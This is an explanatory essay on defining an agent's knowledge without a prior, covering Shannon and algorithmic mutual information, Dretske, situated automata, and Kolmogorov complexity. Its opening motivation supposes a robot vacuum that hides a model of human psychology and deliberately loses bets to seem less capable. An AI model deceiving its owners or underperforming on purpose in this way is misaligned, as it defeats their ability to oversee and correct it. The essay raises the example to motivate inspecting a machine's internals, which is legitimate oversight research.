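# Defining an agent's knowledge without a prior, using algorithmic information theory

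## Why would anyone want to define knowledge without a prior?

Most formal definitions of an agent's knowledge start from probabilities. Someone lists the ways the world could be, gives each a probability, and asks how far the agent's internal state narrows the list. This works well as long as everyone agrees on the list and the probabilities. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, have produced a small literature on whether knowledge can be defined without either. Their main candidate definition measures information by the length of computer programs.

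In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a sequence of six posts, Alex Flint asks what it means, at the level of physics, to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed physical system. His example in the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), is a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about in it. He then asks the same question about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and about a bare list of numbers that changes from one time step to the next. The answer may not assume where the agents are, where an agent stops and its surroundings begin, or how any knowledge is encoded. It must also define "agent" and "computer" if it uses them. Flint asks only for necessary and sufficient conditions, not for a practical detector.

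The motive is practical. Developers train machine-learning systems by searching for a program that performs well, and they often understand little of how that program works inside. Flint's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly built up a model of human psychology. Its owner would want to know this, and might switch the machine off, even if it had never acted on the model. Asking the machine is no use if it might be deceiving its owner. A commenter suggested watching what it is willing to bet on, but Flint answered that a deceptive machine could lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent than it is. Flint therefore wants a definition that someone can apply by inspecting the machine's internals, but concedes that this may be impossible.

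The container also takes away a convenient picture of an agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey, illustrates that picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sits outside the game, sees it only through a screen, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy, by contrast, is an embedded agent, a physical part of the real world she acts on and knows about. She has no clean channel between herself and her surroundings. She is smaller than the world, is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it, and can reason about and alter herself.

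A prior is a probability distribution over possible states that someone holds before looking at the actual state. Bayesian reasoners start with one and discard or reweight possibilities as observations come in. Alexei can do this, but according to *Embedded Agency*, Emmy cannot store even one fully accurate description of a world that contains her, let alone many of them with a probability for each. If that is right, an outside observer cannot simply look up an embedded agent's prior over complete states of its world and use it to say what the agent knows.

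### What Shannon's measure needs

The usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which dates from the 1940s. Suppose an object sits in one of eight boxes, and let X stand for the box. The Shannon entropy of X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the eight boxes are equally likely to hold the object, every p(x) is 1/8 and H(X) is 3 bits. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the object, since each one halves the number of remaining boxes.

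Now add a camera that finds the object and a memory, Y, that stores the number of the box. Shannon mutual information is the average number of bits that one random variable gives about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X) and H(Y) are both 3 bits. The joint entropy H(X,Y) is also 3 bits, because only eight combinations of box and memory occur. The mutual information is therefore 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. If someone cuts the cable and the memory holds a random number instead, all 64 combinations become equally likely, the joint entropy rises to 6 bits, and the mutual information falls to zero. A camera that works half the time and otherwise writes a random number gives about 0.78 bits. This is well under half of 3 because someone reading the memory can't tell which entries are random.

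The measure doesn't depend on how the memory encodes the box number, which makes it well suited to the shipping container. The memory may hold the number in binary, in reversed binary or in some pattern of charges that no human would recognise, and the measure stays at 3 bits as long as different boxes produce different patterns. An investigator can work from physical configurations alone, without knowing that the thing under study is a computer.

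But every term in the formula contains a probability, which can't be read off a photograph of the container at one instant. The photograph shows only an object in box 5 and a memory that reads 5. Flint accepts that mutual information belongs to distributions over configurations and that a single snapshot of two objects does not determine it. He proposes setting up or simulating the container many times with the object in different places. The computer finishes its scan in each run, and the investigator estimates the distribution from the results.

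### Who chooses the runs?

Somebody has to decide which runs to include, and the mutual information depends on that choice. Suppose three investigators consider the same photograph, with the object in box 5 and the same physical memory reading 5. The first starts the runs with the object equally often in each of the eight boxes and gets 3 bits. The second has noticed that only box 5 is large enough for the object, and puts it there every time. X then never varies, so its entropy and the mutual information are both zero. The third has watched the loading crew and puts the object in box 5 in half the runs, spreading the rest evenly over the other seven boxes, which gives about 2.4 bits.

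The wiring can also vary. Suppose the cable shifts the stored number by a random amount from 0 to 7 in each run, wrapping from box 8 back to box 1. Every reading is then equally likely whichever box the object is in, so I(X;Y) is zero, even though the shift was zero in the photographed run and the memory was right. If the wiring is fixed, I(X;Y) is 3 bits again. Whether to treat the wiring as fixed or variable is a choice about the ensemble of runs, and it can't be determined from the photograph.

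Dropping the average gives a score for one object and one reading, but that score still depends on probabilities. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier box 5 becomes once someone reads the memory. With a working camera, the first investigator gets log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the second gets 0 bits, and the third gets log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

A definition of knowledge that uses a prior must specify whose probabilities it uses. If they are the observer's, then what the robot vacuum knows depends on what its owner believes about houses, and two owners could examine the same circuits and correctly arrive at different figures. If they are the vacuum's own, the owner must first find out what the vacuum believes, which is close to what the measure was meant to reveal. Physical frequencies would be more neutral, but they exist only where something repeats, and the sealed container runs through a single history.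 Flint raises a harder case in a reply to a commenter: an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe, set up so that any intelligent species could decode it. Is there no objective difference between that and an ordinary rock from space? Frequencies can't be used to answer this, because nobody has a population of such artefacts to sample from.

Defenders of the ensemble have a good reply. A memory that has been stuck at 5 since it was made also matches the world whenever the object happens to be in box 5, but few people would say it knows where the object is. A working memory would have held a different number if the object had been in another box, and the other runs in the ensemble show this. A definition that starts from one actual state must either recover this difference from the machinery in that state or treat the two memories alike.

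### Dretske's signals

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on this kind of dependence in the 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As the author's own summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), points out, Shannon's theory deals in averages over all the signals a channel can transmit, whereas only a particular signal has a content that a sentence can express. There is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. Dretske keeps Shannon's conditional probabilities and uses them to say what one signal carries. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

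P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Suppose a chess player learns that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares it could have moved to, the message also carries the information that the knight is on that one. To a player without this knowledge, the same message carries only the news about the first square. Knowledge, in turn, is belief that such information causes. If a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more, and the pattern produces the belief that the friend has arrived, the listener knows it. If any loud knock would have produced the same belief, and someone else could have been at the door, the listener does not.

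Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1 because a lower threshold, such as 0.9, would cause problems. A signal that made F and G each 0.91 probable could carry the information that F holds and the information that G holds, without carrying the information that both hold. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, A may have a probability below 0.9 given C, so C would not carry the information that A holds, even though each link meets the threshold. And someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not know from the proportions alone that the ball is red, although the probability is 0.94. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, thought the requirement was a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan.

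If a signal must raise a probability to 1 to carry information, very little information might ever be transmitted. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. If all of this counts as possible, no reading makes any voltage certain. Dretske answers that talk of information presupposes stable background conditions, which he calls "channel conditions", whose possible failures have a probability of zero for the purpose at hand. Similarly, people call a refrigerator empty even though it contains air. He admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding which conditions are stable enough to qualify, and claims that the everyday concept of knowledge contains the same element.

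This is a persuasive account of the everyday concept, but it is less useful to the owner of the vacuum cleaner. Dretske insists that information is objective and would exist without anyone to interpret it. He also insists that k raises no special difficulty, because one can explain the receiver's earlier knowledge by applying the definition again to earlier signals. But some background remains after k is gone, and it leads to the same disagreement that the first two investigators had. A memory reading of 5 carries information about the box if the background leaves open which box can hold the object, but not if it already includes the fact that only box 5 can.

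### Truth in every possible state

Dretske's definition uses probability only to distinguish 1 from anything less. If there are finitely many states, and the excluded ones have probability zero, "F has probability 1 given the signal" means that F is true in every remaining state in which the signal occurs, whatever the exact probabilities of those states. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) similarly restates Dretske's account in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity.

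Computer scientists had reached a similar definition in the 1980s from a different starting point. In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Stanley Rosenschein (1985) proposed the situated-automata approach, which describes a machine's knowledge by how its states relate to states of its environment. He was opposing the prevailing view in artificial intelligence, that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence or encodes other sentences from which it follows by rule. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) developed the approach into a way of designing machines in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) say that a machine variable carries the information that p, in a given state of the world, if p is true in every possible world state in which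 the variable has the same value.

One of their examples is a register that holds a validity bit and a number, and tracks the age of a person named Fred. The value (1, 14) corresponds to all the states in which Fred is at least 14. When the bit is 0, the register carries no information about his age. If the designer's description of the world includes the rule that people of 18 can vote, then a register at (1, 18) also carries the information that Fred can vote, even though the machine stores no sentence about voting. Without that rule in the description, the same register value doesn't carry the information that he can vote.

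Researchers on distributed systems, which are networks of processors that exchange messages, used the same idea. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) say that a component knows a fact if the fact is true in every global state of the system in which the component has its current local state. They describe this notion as external, meaning that the designer uses it to reason about the system and the component cannot answer questions based on it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, add that a processor need not be aware of what it knows or do any computation to obtain it. Under this definition, everything a processor knows is true. The processor also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and it knows what it does and does not know. Halpern and Moses do not think there is a single correct definition, and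 they say that other applications may need one that takes computing power into account.

Much of this fits Flint's requirements. The definition is based on the machine's internal states, applies however the machine encodes information, and doesn't require questioning the machine or using probabilities. Rosenschein and Kaelbling also found a technical advantage to omitting probabilities. If one register carries the information that p and another carries the information that q, the pair carries the information that "p and q", so a designer can build parts separately and combine them. Probabilistic information can't always be combined this way, because a condition that is very likely given the state of one part may be very unlikely given the states of the others.

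The definition still needs a set of possible states. Halpern and Moses identify a system with the set of all its possible runs, which depends on assumptions about the system and its surroundings. If the possible runs for the container are the eight placements with a working camera, a memory that reads 5 knows that the object is in box 5. Adding a single run in which the camera jams and the memory reads 5 while the object is in box 2 leaves the memory knowing only that the object is in one of those two boxes. Mutual information would hardly change if that run had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, but a set of runs doesn't record how likely each run is. If the set instead contains only runs with the object in box 5, every item in the container, even an empty crate, counts as knowing where the object is, although the mutual information is zero. Halpern and Moses note more generally that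 even a processor that cannot tell any two situations apart knows every fact that is true throughout the system.

The assumptions can matter in less obvious ways. Fagin and colleagues consider Alice, who does not know whether p is true. She does know that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, Bob does not know that it is false. If p is a fact about the weather, and the two of them observe it, forget nothing and exchange honest messages that get through, Alice can never be in this position. If p were false, Bob could truthfully tell her that he did not know p, and she would work out that p was false, although neither of them had any evidence for it. So p must be true, and since Alice can follow this argument, she would know it. But Alice can be in this position if p is "the line between us is working". She sends a greeting and gets no confirmation, while Bob receives it and so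 knows p. This is possible because p now affects which messages can arrive, and therefore which runs are possible.

A set of possible states requires less information than a prior, which also needs a weight for each state. An engineer can usually supply the set, having designed the machine and written down the conditions in which it should work. Flint's investigator has a sealed container and a program that a search process produced, but no such document. Including every state the laws of physics permit would make the set too large, because a stray fluctuation can set the memory to 5 with the object in any box. With that set, the memory would count as containing no knowledge of where the object is. In the comments under Flint's opening post, Chloe Thompson suggested a measure that doesn't require a set of possible states. It takes the shortest program that outputs the object's position and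 measures how much shorter the program could be if it could also read the memory.

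## How can one object carry information about another without probabilities?

Thompson's suggestion uses a quantity that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin defined independently in the 1960s. Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in an individual object. He accepted that probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he could not see how to use them to measure the information in a novel, or in its translation relative to the original. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long and intricate each message is.

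### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed computer, called the reference machine, print x and stop. The program is also a string of 0s and 1s. The reference machine is universal, which means it can imitate any other such computer. Given a description of the other computer followed by a program for it, the reference machine prints what that computer would have printed. An ordinary programming language with unlimited memory can do this.

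A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. So do the first million binary digits of π, which look patternless but can be computed by a short program. The result of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^980 programs shorter than 980 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Strings with no description much shorter than themselves are called random or incompressible, whatever process produced them.

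K(x) is a definite number once the machine is chosen, although no program can calculate it for every string. Choosing a different machine could change K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits.

Programs must also be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The machine can then detect where a program ends, and two programs can be joined without a separator. This makes programs only slightly longer. A program that contains a 1,000-bit string in full must also include the string's length, which takes about 20 extra bits in a standard code, and an instruction to print the string. The round figures below leave out overheads of this size.

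### Describing one string with the help of another

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also has y as input. If y is identical to x, the program can just copy its input, so K(x|y) is close to zero. The program can ignore y if it doesn't help, so K(x|y) is never more than a few bits above K(x). Kolmogorov called the difference K(x) − K(x|y) the amount of information in y about x, as *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) recounts.

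A second route starts from the pair. K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings in a form that keeps them apart. Algorithmic mutual information is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

This has the same form as Shannon's formula, with program lengths in place of entropies. The chain rule connects it to Kolmogorov's difference:

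K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x\*) + O(1)

Here x\* is the shortest program for x, and O(1) is an error that stays below some fixed number of bits for all strings. One direction of the rule is easy to prove, because a program can print the pair by running x\* to get x and then running a second program that computes y with the help of x\*. It is harder to prove that no joint description can be much shorter.

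A counting argument nearly proves that describing x and then y takes no more bits than describing them together. Suppose a k-bit program prints the pair (x, y). Given x, we can list every string that some program of at most k bits prints paired with x. If the list has about 2^m entries, m bits are enough to pick out y. There are only about 2^k programs of at most k bits, so at most about 2^(k−m) strings can have lists this long, and about k − m bits are enough to pick out x. Describing x and then y therefore takes about (k − m) + m = k bits. The description must also specify k and m, which adds an error that grows with the logarithm of the lengths. Reducing the error to a constant takes a harder proof.

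Putting the chain rule into the definition of I(x:y) gives the symmetry of information:

I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x|y\*) + O(1) = K(y) − K(y|x\*) + O(1)

So x carries as much information about y as y does about x. In Shannon's theory this follows directly from the definitions, because individual differences average out. Grünwald and Vitányi call it "truly remarkable" that this symmetry also holds for individual objects.

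These formulas use the shortest program x\* because it contains slightly more information than x. Running x\* gives x, and counting its bits gives K(x), which can't be calculated in general from x alone. Given both x and K(x), one can find x\* by running all programs of length K(x) side by side until one prints x. The only extra information in x\* is therefore K(x). For a string of n bits, K(x) takes about log₂ n bits to write down, which is about 10 bits for a 1,000-bit string and 20 for a million-bit one. If the formulas use x and y instead of x\* and y\*, they hold only up to an error of this logarithmic size.

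Levin (2026, first published in 1984) points out in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* that such an error is negligible compared with the complexities but can be larger than the mutual information. If an agent with a million-bit memory had picked up only 15 bits about its surroundings, an error of 20 bits could hide all of that information.

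Algorithmic mutual information has a floor and a ceiling. It can't fall below zero by more than a constant, because joining the shortest programs for x and y already describes the pair. It can't rise far above the smaller of the two complexities either, because a conditional complexity is never negative:

I(x:y) ≤ min(K(x), K(y)) + O(1)

A memory with a complexity of 1,000 bits therefore can't carry much more than 1,000 bits about anything. And if a 200-bit program prints the complete state of a world, no memory can carry much more than 200 bits about that world, however large the world is.

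The floor is an advantage over one of Shannon's ways of scoring a single reading, which measures how much the reading lowers the reader's uncertainty and can give a negative result. Suppose a warning light comes on 2% of the time. When it is off, the machine is certainly sound, and when it is on, the chance of a fault is one half. Before looking, the owner has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the machine. When the light comes on, the uncertainty rises to 1 bit, so by this measure the reading has provided about −0.92 bits of information. Grünwald and Vitányi give a similar example and say that a negative amount contradicts the ordinary notion of information.

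### The proposal

The candidate definition of knowledge is now short. If a is the state of an agent and w the state of its world, both written as strings, then what the agent knows about the world is

K(w) − K(w|a)

This is the formula in Thompson's 2021 comment under Flint's post. It uses plain a instead of a\*, so it can be smaller than I(a:w) by a logarithmic amount, but it can't exceed it by more than a constant. The two are nearly interchangeable for long strings.

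Thompson was building on a proposal by another commenter, Chris Leong, to measure knowledge by the simplest program that reproduces a given string. Flint had replied that a random string and a string describing the fundamental laws of physics would both have high Kolmogorov complexity, and had asked what gives an agent power over its environment in the second case. Thompson's difference solves part of this problem. A random string unconnected with the world has high complexity but scores about zero, because it doesn't shorten a description of the world.

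The definition also counts accidental matches as knowledge. If someone puts a dot on a map at random and it happens to match the position of an object, the map counts as containing knowledge of that position. Thompson welcomed this because an investigator could judge whether an inscribed rock from outer space contains knowledge without knowing how the inscription came about. Thompson suggested that anyone who wanted to count only reliable correlations could average the quantity over many cases.

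Thompson soon had doubts about both versions. The original aim was to capture how usable information is. A street map and sensor readings from a go-kart may contain the same facts about a district, but getting an answer from the readings takes more work. Thompson realised that the formula measures the length of a program and ignores the time and memory needed to run it. If a short program can turn the readings into the map, the readings score about as well as the map, however long the program takes to run. Thompson also worried that the averaged version comes close to Shannon mutual information, which Flint had already considered.

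The definition is also not useful for small cases, such as a memory that reads 5 while the object is in box 5. The box number in the shipping container contains at most 3 bits of information, and the constants in all these formulas can easily be larger than that. The definition is useful only for long records, such as the contents of several hundred boxes or a detailed image of the container.

In a later post on the physics of optimisation, Daniel C makes the stronger claim that algorithmic mutual information is objective, because an agent's physical state and that of the system it acts on are enough to determine it. It measures how much the shortest description of one shrinks when the other is given, so it doesn't depend on anyone's subjective probability distribution. Daniel C adds that an agent's beliefs must be physically encoded somewhere in the agent, and that this encoding has a definite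 amount of algorithmic mutual information with the environment. If so, an investigator could measure what an embedded agent knows without first working out its prior. The claim assumes a reference machine and a way of writing physical states as strings.

### A thousand random bits

Let w be a random string of 1,000 bits, so K(w) is about 1,000. The agent's state a can be related to w in several ways, one of which uses the XOR operation. XOR compares two strings position by position and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If w began 1011 and a second string, the key, began 0110, the result would begin 1101. Applying the same key to 1101 recovers 1011. In the table, the key is a random 1,000-bit string chosen independently of w.

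| Agent's state a | K(a) | K(a,w) | Bits still needed to print w from a | I(a:w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of w | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The first half of w | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| An unrelated random string | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| w XORed with the key | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| w XORed with the key, plus the key | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first three rows match common sense. In the fourth, someone has computed a directly from w, and changing any bit of w would have changed a bit of a. Yet a doesn't help print w, because a suitable key could turn any 1,000-bit string into a. The key alone doesn't help either, since it was chosen without reference to w, but a and the key together determine w completely. The information in an agent, in this sense, isn't always the sum of the information in its parts, so an investigator who examined two memory chips separately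 could find nothing in either, even though the pair held a perfect record.

The fourth row resembles the cable in the container that shifted the stored number by a random amount. Shannon's measure gave zero there because the shift varied across the runs. The algorithmic measure depends only on the key that was actually used. If the key was a string of 1,000 zeros, a is a copy of w and I(a:w) is 1,000, whatever process produced the key.

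Cryptographers face the same issue. Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, consider a secret key made by tossing a fair coin. This process is perfect by the standards of Shannon's theory. If the coin happens to produce all zeros, the key is useless in practice, but Shannon's theory can't express what is wrong with it. Kolmogorov complexity captures the problem, because a very short program can produce the all-zero key.

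### What happens on average

Thompson's second doubt rested on a theorem in Grünwald and Vitányi's paper. Let P be a joint distribution over pairs of strings, let some program compute its probabilities to any accuracy, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that does so. If pairs (x,y) are drawn from P, then, up to a constant,

I(X;Y) − K(P) ≤ average of I(x:y) ≤ I(X;Y) + 2K(P)

The proof first bounds the average of K(x) for single strings. This average is at least the entropy H(X), because Shannon showed that no self-delimiting code has an average length below the entropy. It is at most about H(X) + K(P), because a program can describe P in K(P) bits and then use a code suited to P, in which likely strings have short code words. The same bounds apply to y and to the pair. In K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the average of each positive term can exceed its entropy by about K(P), which gives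 the 2K(P) on the right. The average of the negative term can also exceed its entropy by about K(P), which gives the −K(P) on the left.

The two measures nearly agree when the distribution is simple. Suppose that under P, both parties receive the same results of 1,000 fair coin tosses. Then I(X;Y) is 1,000 bits, and because a short program computes P, the average of I(x:y) is also close to 1,000 bits.

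When P is complex, Shannon and algorithmic mutual information can differ greatly, and either can be the larger. Suppose P always produces the same pair, two copies of one particular random 1,000-bit string. I(X;Y) is zero because the output never varies, but the two copies have about 1,000 bits of algorithmic mutual information. The theorem allows this gap because a program for P must contain the string, so K(P) is also about 1,000.

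Now suppose that x is a fresh random string on each occasion, and that y is x XORed with a random 1,000-bit key that never changes. Someone who knows P knows the key and can recover x from y, so I(X;Y) is 1,000 bits. The algorithmic mutual information between a typical x and y is close to zero, because neither string includes the key. Shannon's measure has the advantage of not depending on how a memory encodes its contents, whereas the algorithmic measure can fall by up to the number of bits it takes to specify the code. This loss matters less for a larger memory. If the same key scrambled a million-bit record, one block after another, the scrambled record would still carry about 999,000 bits of information about the original.

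The disagreement disappears if every program receives P as an extra input. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the average of the resulting mutual information, I(x:y|P), equals I(X;Y) up to a constant, even if no program can compute P. Shannon's figure is therefore the average information one string gives about the other to a reader who already has the distribution, while the algorithmic figure is the information it gives to a reader who starts with only the reference machine.

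Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) make a similar distinction in physics in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*. They base the entropy of an individual state on its Kolmogorov complexity, and treat the usual entropy as an average for someone who knows in advance how the states are distributed.

This weakens Thompson's second doubt. The average comes close to Shannon mutual information only when the distribution is simple, and nobody has to take the average. It also explains why the investigators of the container disagreed. Each had built different background facts into the ensemble of runs, and Shannon's measure does not count facts that are already built in. But the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner would want to know if it contained a model of human psychology, even if nothing in the model would surprise a psychologist.

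### Processing adds almost nothing

A measure of knowledge would be of little use if an agent could raise its score by shuffling its own memory. Shannon's measure excludes this through the data processing inequality: no function of Y has more mutual information with X than Y itself has. Levin proved a counterpart for individual strings. In the form that Grünwald and Vitányi give, if a program q turns the agent's state a into a new state b, then

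I(b:w) ≤ I(a:w) + K(q) + O(1)

The proof compares two ways of computing w from a. The first uses the shortest program that does this directly. The second turns a into b, which takes about K(q) bits, and then computes w from b. These two steps also form a program that computes w from a, so the shortest program can't be much longer than the two steps combined. Therefore, if w has a short description given b, it has a description given a that is at most about K(q) bits longer.

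The K(q) term is needed because a program can contain facts of its own. Suppose an agent holds the first half of the 1,000-bit string w. Running a 50-bit program on its memory can't raise its information about w much above 550 bits. A program that writes in the missing half would raise it to 1,000 bits, but that program would have to be about 500 bits long, and whoever supplied it would already have had the missing half.

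Guessing doesn't overcome the limit either. If the processing includes coin tosses, the chance of gaining d bits is at most 2^−d, up to a constant factor, so a gain of 20 bits is roughly a one-in-a-million event. Levin compares this to a police interrogation: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" The same limit makes Thompson's lucky dot less troubling. Chance will often produce a match worth 3 bits but practically never one worth 1,000, so it is a very poor explanation for a long record's high score.

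An agent must therefore get new information about its world from something that already carries it, such as the world itself, a sensor or another agent. A less welcome consequence of the law is that an agent that spends a year working out what follows from its data knows no more than when it started, apart from whatever the program it ran contributed. Halpern and Moses's definition for processors has the same consequence.

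*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies conservation to prediction. A predictor here gives a probability to each next bit of a sequence, and its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the whole sequence that occurred. The paper compares an arbitrary predictor with a universal one, which combines the predictions of all programs and gives more weight to shorter programs. The universal predictor can also use a store of background data, while the arbitrary one has only its own code and a supply of random bits.

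The universal predictor's loss exceeds another predictor's by at most a constant plus the algorithmic mutual information between the other predictor's code and the sequence, given the background data. We can read this mutual information, a slightly asymmetric version of I(x:y), as the extent to which the other predictor "knew the answer" in advance. If a predictor of next year's share prices does 300 bits better than the universal one, its code must already contain roughly 300 bits of information about those prices. The bound doesn't depend on the code's overall complexity. A predictor that carries endless random bits has infinite complexity, but its mutual information with the data can still be small. No short program can create information about the data, so cleverness alone can't produce a predictor that far outperforms the universal one.

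### Agreeing on a secret

K(x) and K(x|y) are lengths of actual programs. I(x:y) is calculated by adding and subtracting such lengths, which leaves open whether it measures anything two people could use. Romashchenko and Zimand answered this question with a problem from cryptography. Alice holds x and Bob holds y, and they can talk only over a public line where an eavesdropper hears everything. They want to agree on a secret key, a string that remains incompressible even for someone who has the full transcript of their conversation.

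In the paper's own example, Alice has a random line, given by its slope and intercept, and Bob has a random point on that line, given by two coordinates. Each of these four numbers takes 500 bits, so each party holds 1,000 bits. The arithmetic is done in a finite field to avoid rounding errors. Once the line is known, one coordinate determines the point, so the pair has a complexity of about 1,500 bits, and I(x:y) is 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,500 = 500. Alice announces the slope, and Bob uses it and his point to work out the intercept. They use the 500-bit intercept as their key. The eavesdropper has heard only the slope, and so learns nothing about the intercept.

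Romashchenko and Zimand prove that this works for any two strings of n bits. Up to an error of order log n, Alice and Bob can with high probability agree on a key of length I(x:y), and no protocol can give them a longer one. In the general method, Alice sends a fingerprint of x, a scrambled summary about K(x|y) bits long. Bob goes through all the strings that programs of up to that length can produce from y until he finds one with the same fingerprint, which with high probability is x. Both then compute a second fingerprint of x, of length K(x) − K(x|y), and use it as the key.

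Alice and Bob can't increase their shared secret information by talking to each other. Romashchenko and Zimand show that if Alice computes her messages only from her string x and what she has already heard, and Bob computes his only from his string y and what he has heard, the messages don't increase the mutual information of x and y. A message from someone who knows both strings can increase it. Suppose x and y are unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits, and a third person publishes x XOR y. Alice and Bob can then work out each other's strings and use x as a key, while the eavesdropper has only the XOR. The mutual information of x and y was zero before the announcement and is 1,000 bits given the announcement.

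The theorem requires Alice and Bob to know the three complexities K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) beforehand; otherwise, the protocol may produce meaningless output. Bob's search is also far too slow to be practical in general. Still, the theorem gives I(a:w) a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about a or w. If Alice had a complete record of the world and Bob had a copy of the agent's memory, I(a:w) would be about the length of the longest secret they could establish by communicating in public.

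The conversation is often essential. If x and y are random 1,000-bit strings with the same first half, each party could pick out the shared 500 bits alone. But another pair can have the same three complexities, and so the same mutual information, without containing a passage that accounts for all of it. Peter Gács and János Körner showed in 1973 that the longest string both parties can extract separately may be much shorter than the mutual information. An agent can therefore have 500 bits of information about its world even if an investigator could not extract a 500-bit description of part of the world from its memory.

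## Has the prior gone, or has it moved into the choice of computer?

Program lengths depend on the computer that runs the programs. Thompson's formula contains no probabilities, but an investigator must choose a reference machine to apply it, and two investigators may choose different ones. The maximum difference between their answers depends on the length of the program each machine needs to simulate the other.

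### Changing the machine

Let U and V be two universal machines. To imitate V, U needs a description of V in front of each program, which programmers call an interpreter. Take the shortest interpreter in each direction, and let c be the length of the longer one. The invariance theorem then says that for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) sets out the short proof. If the interpreter for V is put in front of V's shortest program for x, U prints x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction. The constant c doesn't depend on x because the same interpreters work for every x.

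Algorithmic mutual information, I(x:y), adds two complexities and subtracts a third. Changing the machine can shift each by up to c, so it can change I(x:y) by up to 3c. Thompson's difference, K(w) − K(w|a), has only two terms, so it can change by up to 2c.

Suppose a machine requires the same 100-bit password at the start of every program. Every complexity rises by 100 bits, so I(x:y) rises by 100 + 100 − 100 = 100 bits for every pair of strings, including those for a rock and an unrelated world. Thompson's difference doesn't change, because the added bits cancel. Other changes of machine affect both formulas.

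### The universal prior

Now feed a universal machine with coin tosses instead of a chosen program. The chance that it prints x and stops is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x, and |p| is the length of p. This is the universal prior. Each program has weight 2 to the minus its length because that is the chance of tossing exactly those bits. The weights of all strings add up to less than 1, since some runs never stop.

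The coding theorem connects this prior with complexity:

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1)

Half of the coding theorem is immediate, because the shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. The other half is that many long programs together can't give a string much weight unless it also has a short program.

To prove this, we run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of the weight found for each string. Whenever the total for x reaches a higher power of two, say 2^(−k), we reserve a code word of k + 1 bits for x. The code words for x use at most m(x) of the available weight, so together all the code words use at most 1, and a theorem on codes guarantees that there is room for them. The shortest code word for x is within 2 bits of −log₂ m(x). A fixed program can decode any code word by repeating the procedure until it makes the same reservation,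 and this program adds only a constant to the length.

The same theorem holds for pairs, with m(x,y) as the chance of printing the pair. Putting it into the definition of algorithmic mutual information gives

I(x:y) = log₂ [m(x,y) / (m(x) m(y))] + O(1)

If x is a random string of 1,000 bits and y is a copy of it, then m(x), m(y) and m(x,y) are all roughly 2^(−1000), and the formula gives 1,000 bits. If y is instead an unrelated random string of the same length, m(x,y) is roughly 2^(−2000) and the formula gives zero.

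The investigators of the shipping container could each have scored a single reading this way, using different distributions. Statisticians call this score pointwise mutual information. Algorithmic mutual information is the same score with m as the distribution. In their work on prediction, Ebtekar and colleagues define their version of mutual information directly as the logarithm of a ratio of two universal priors.

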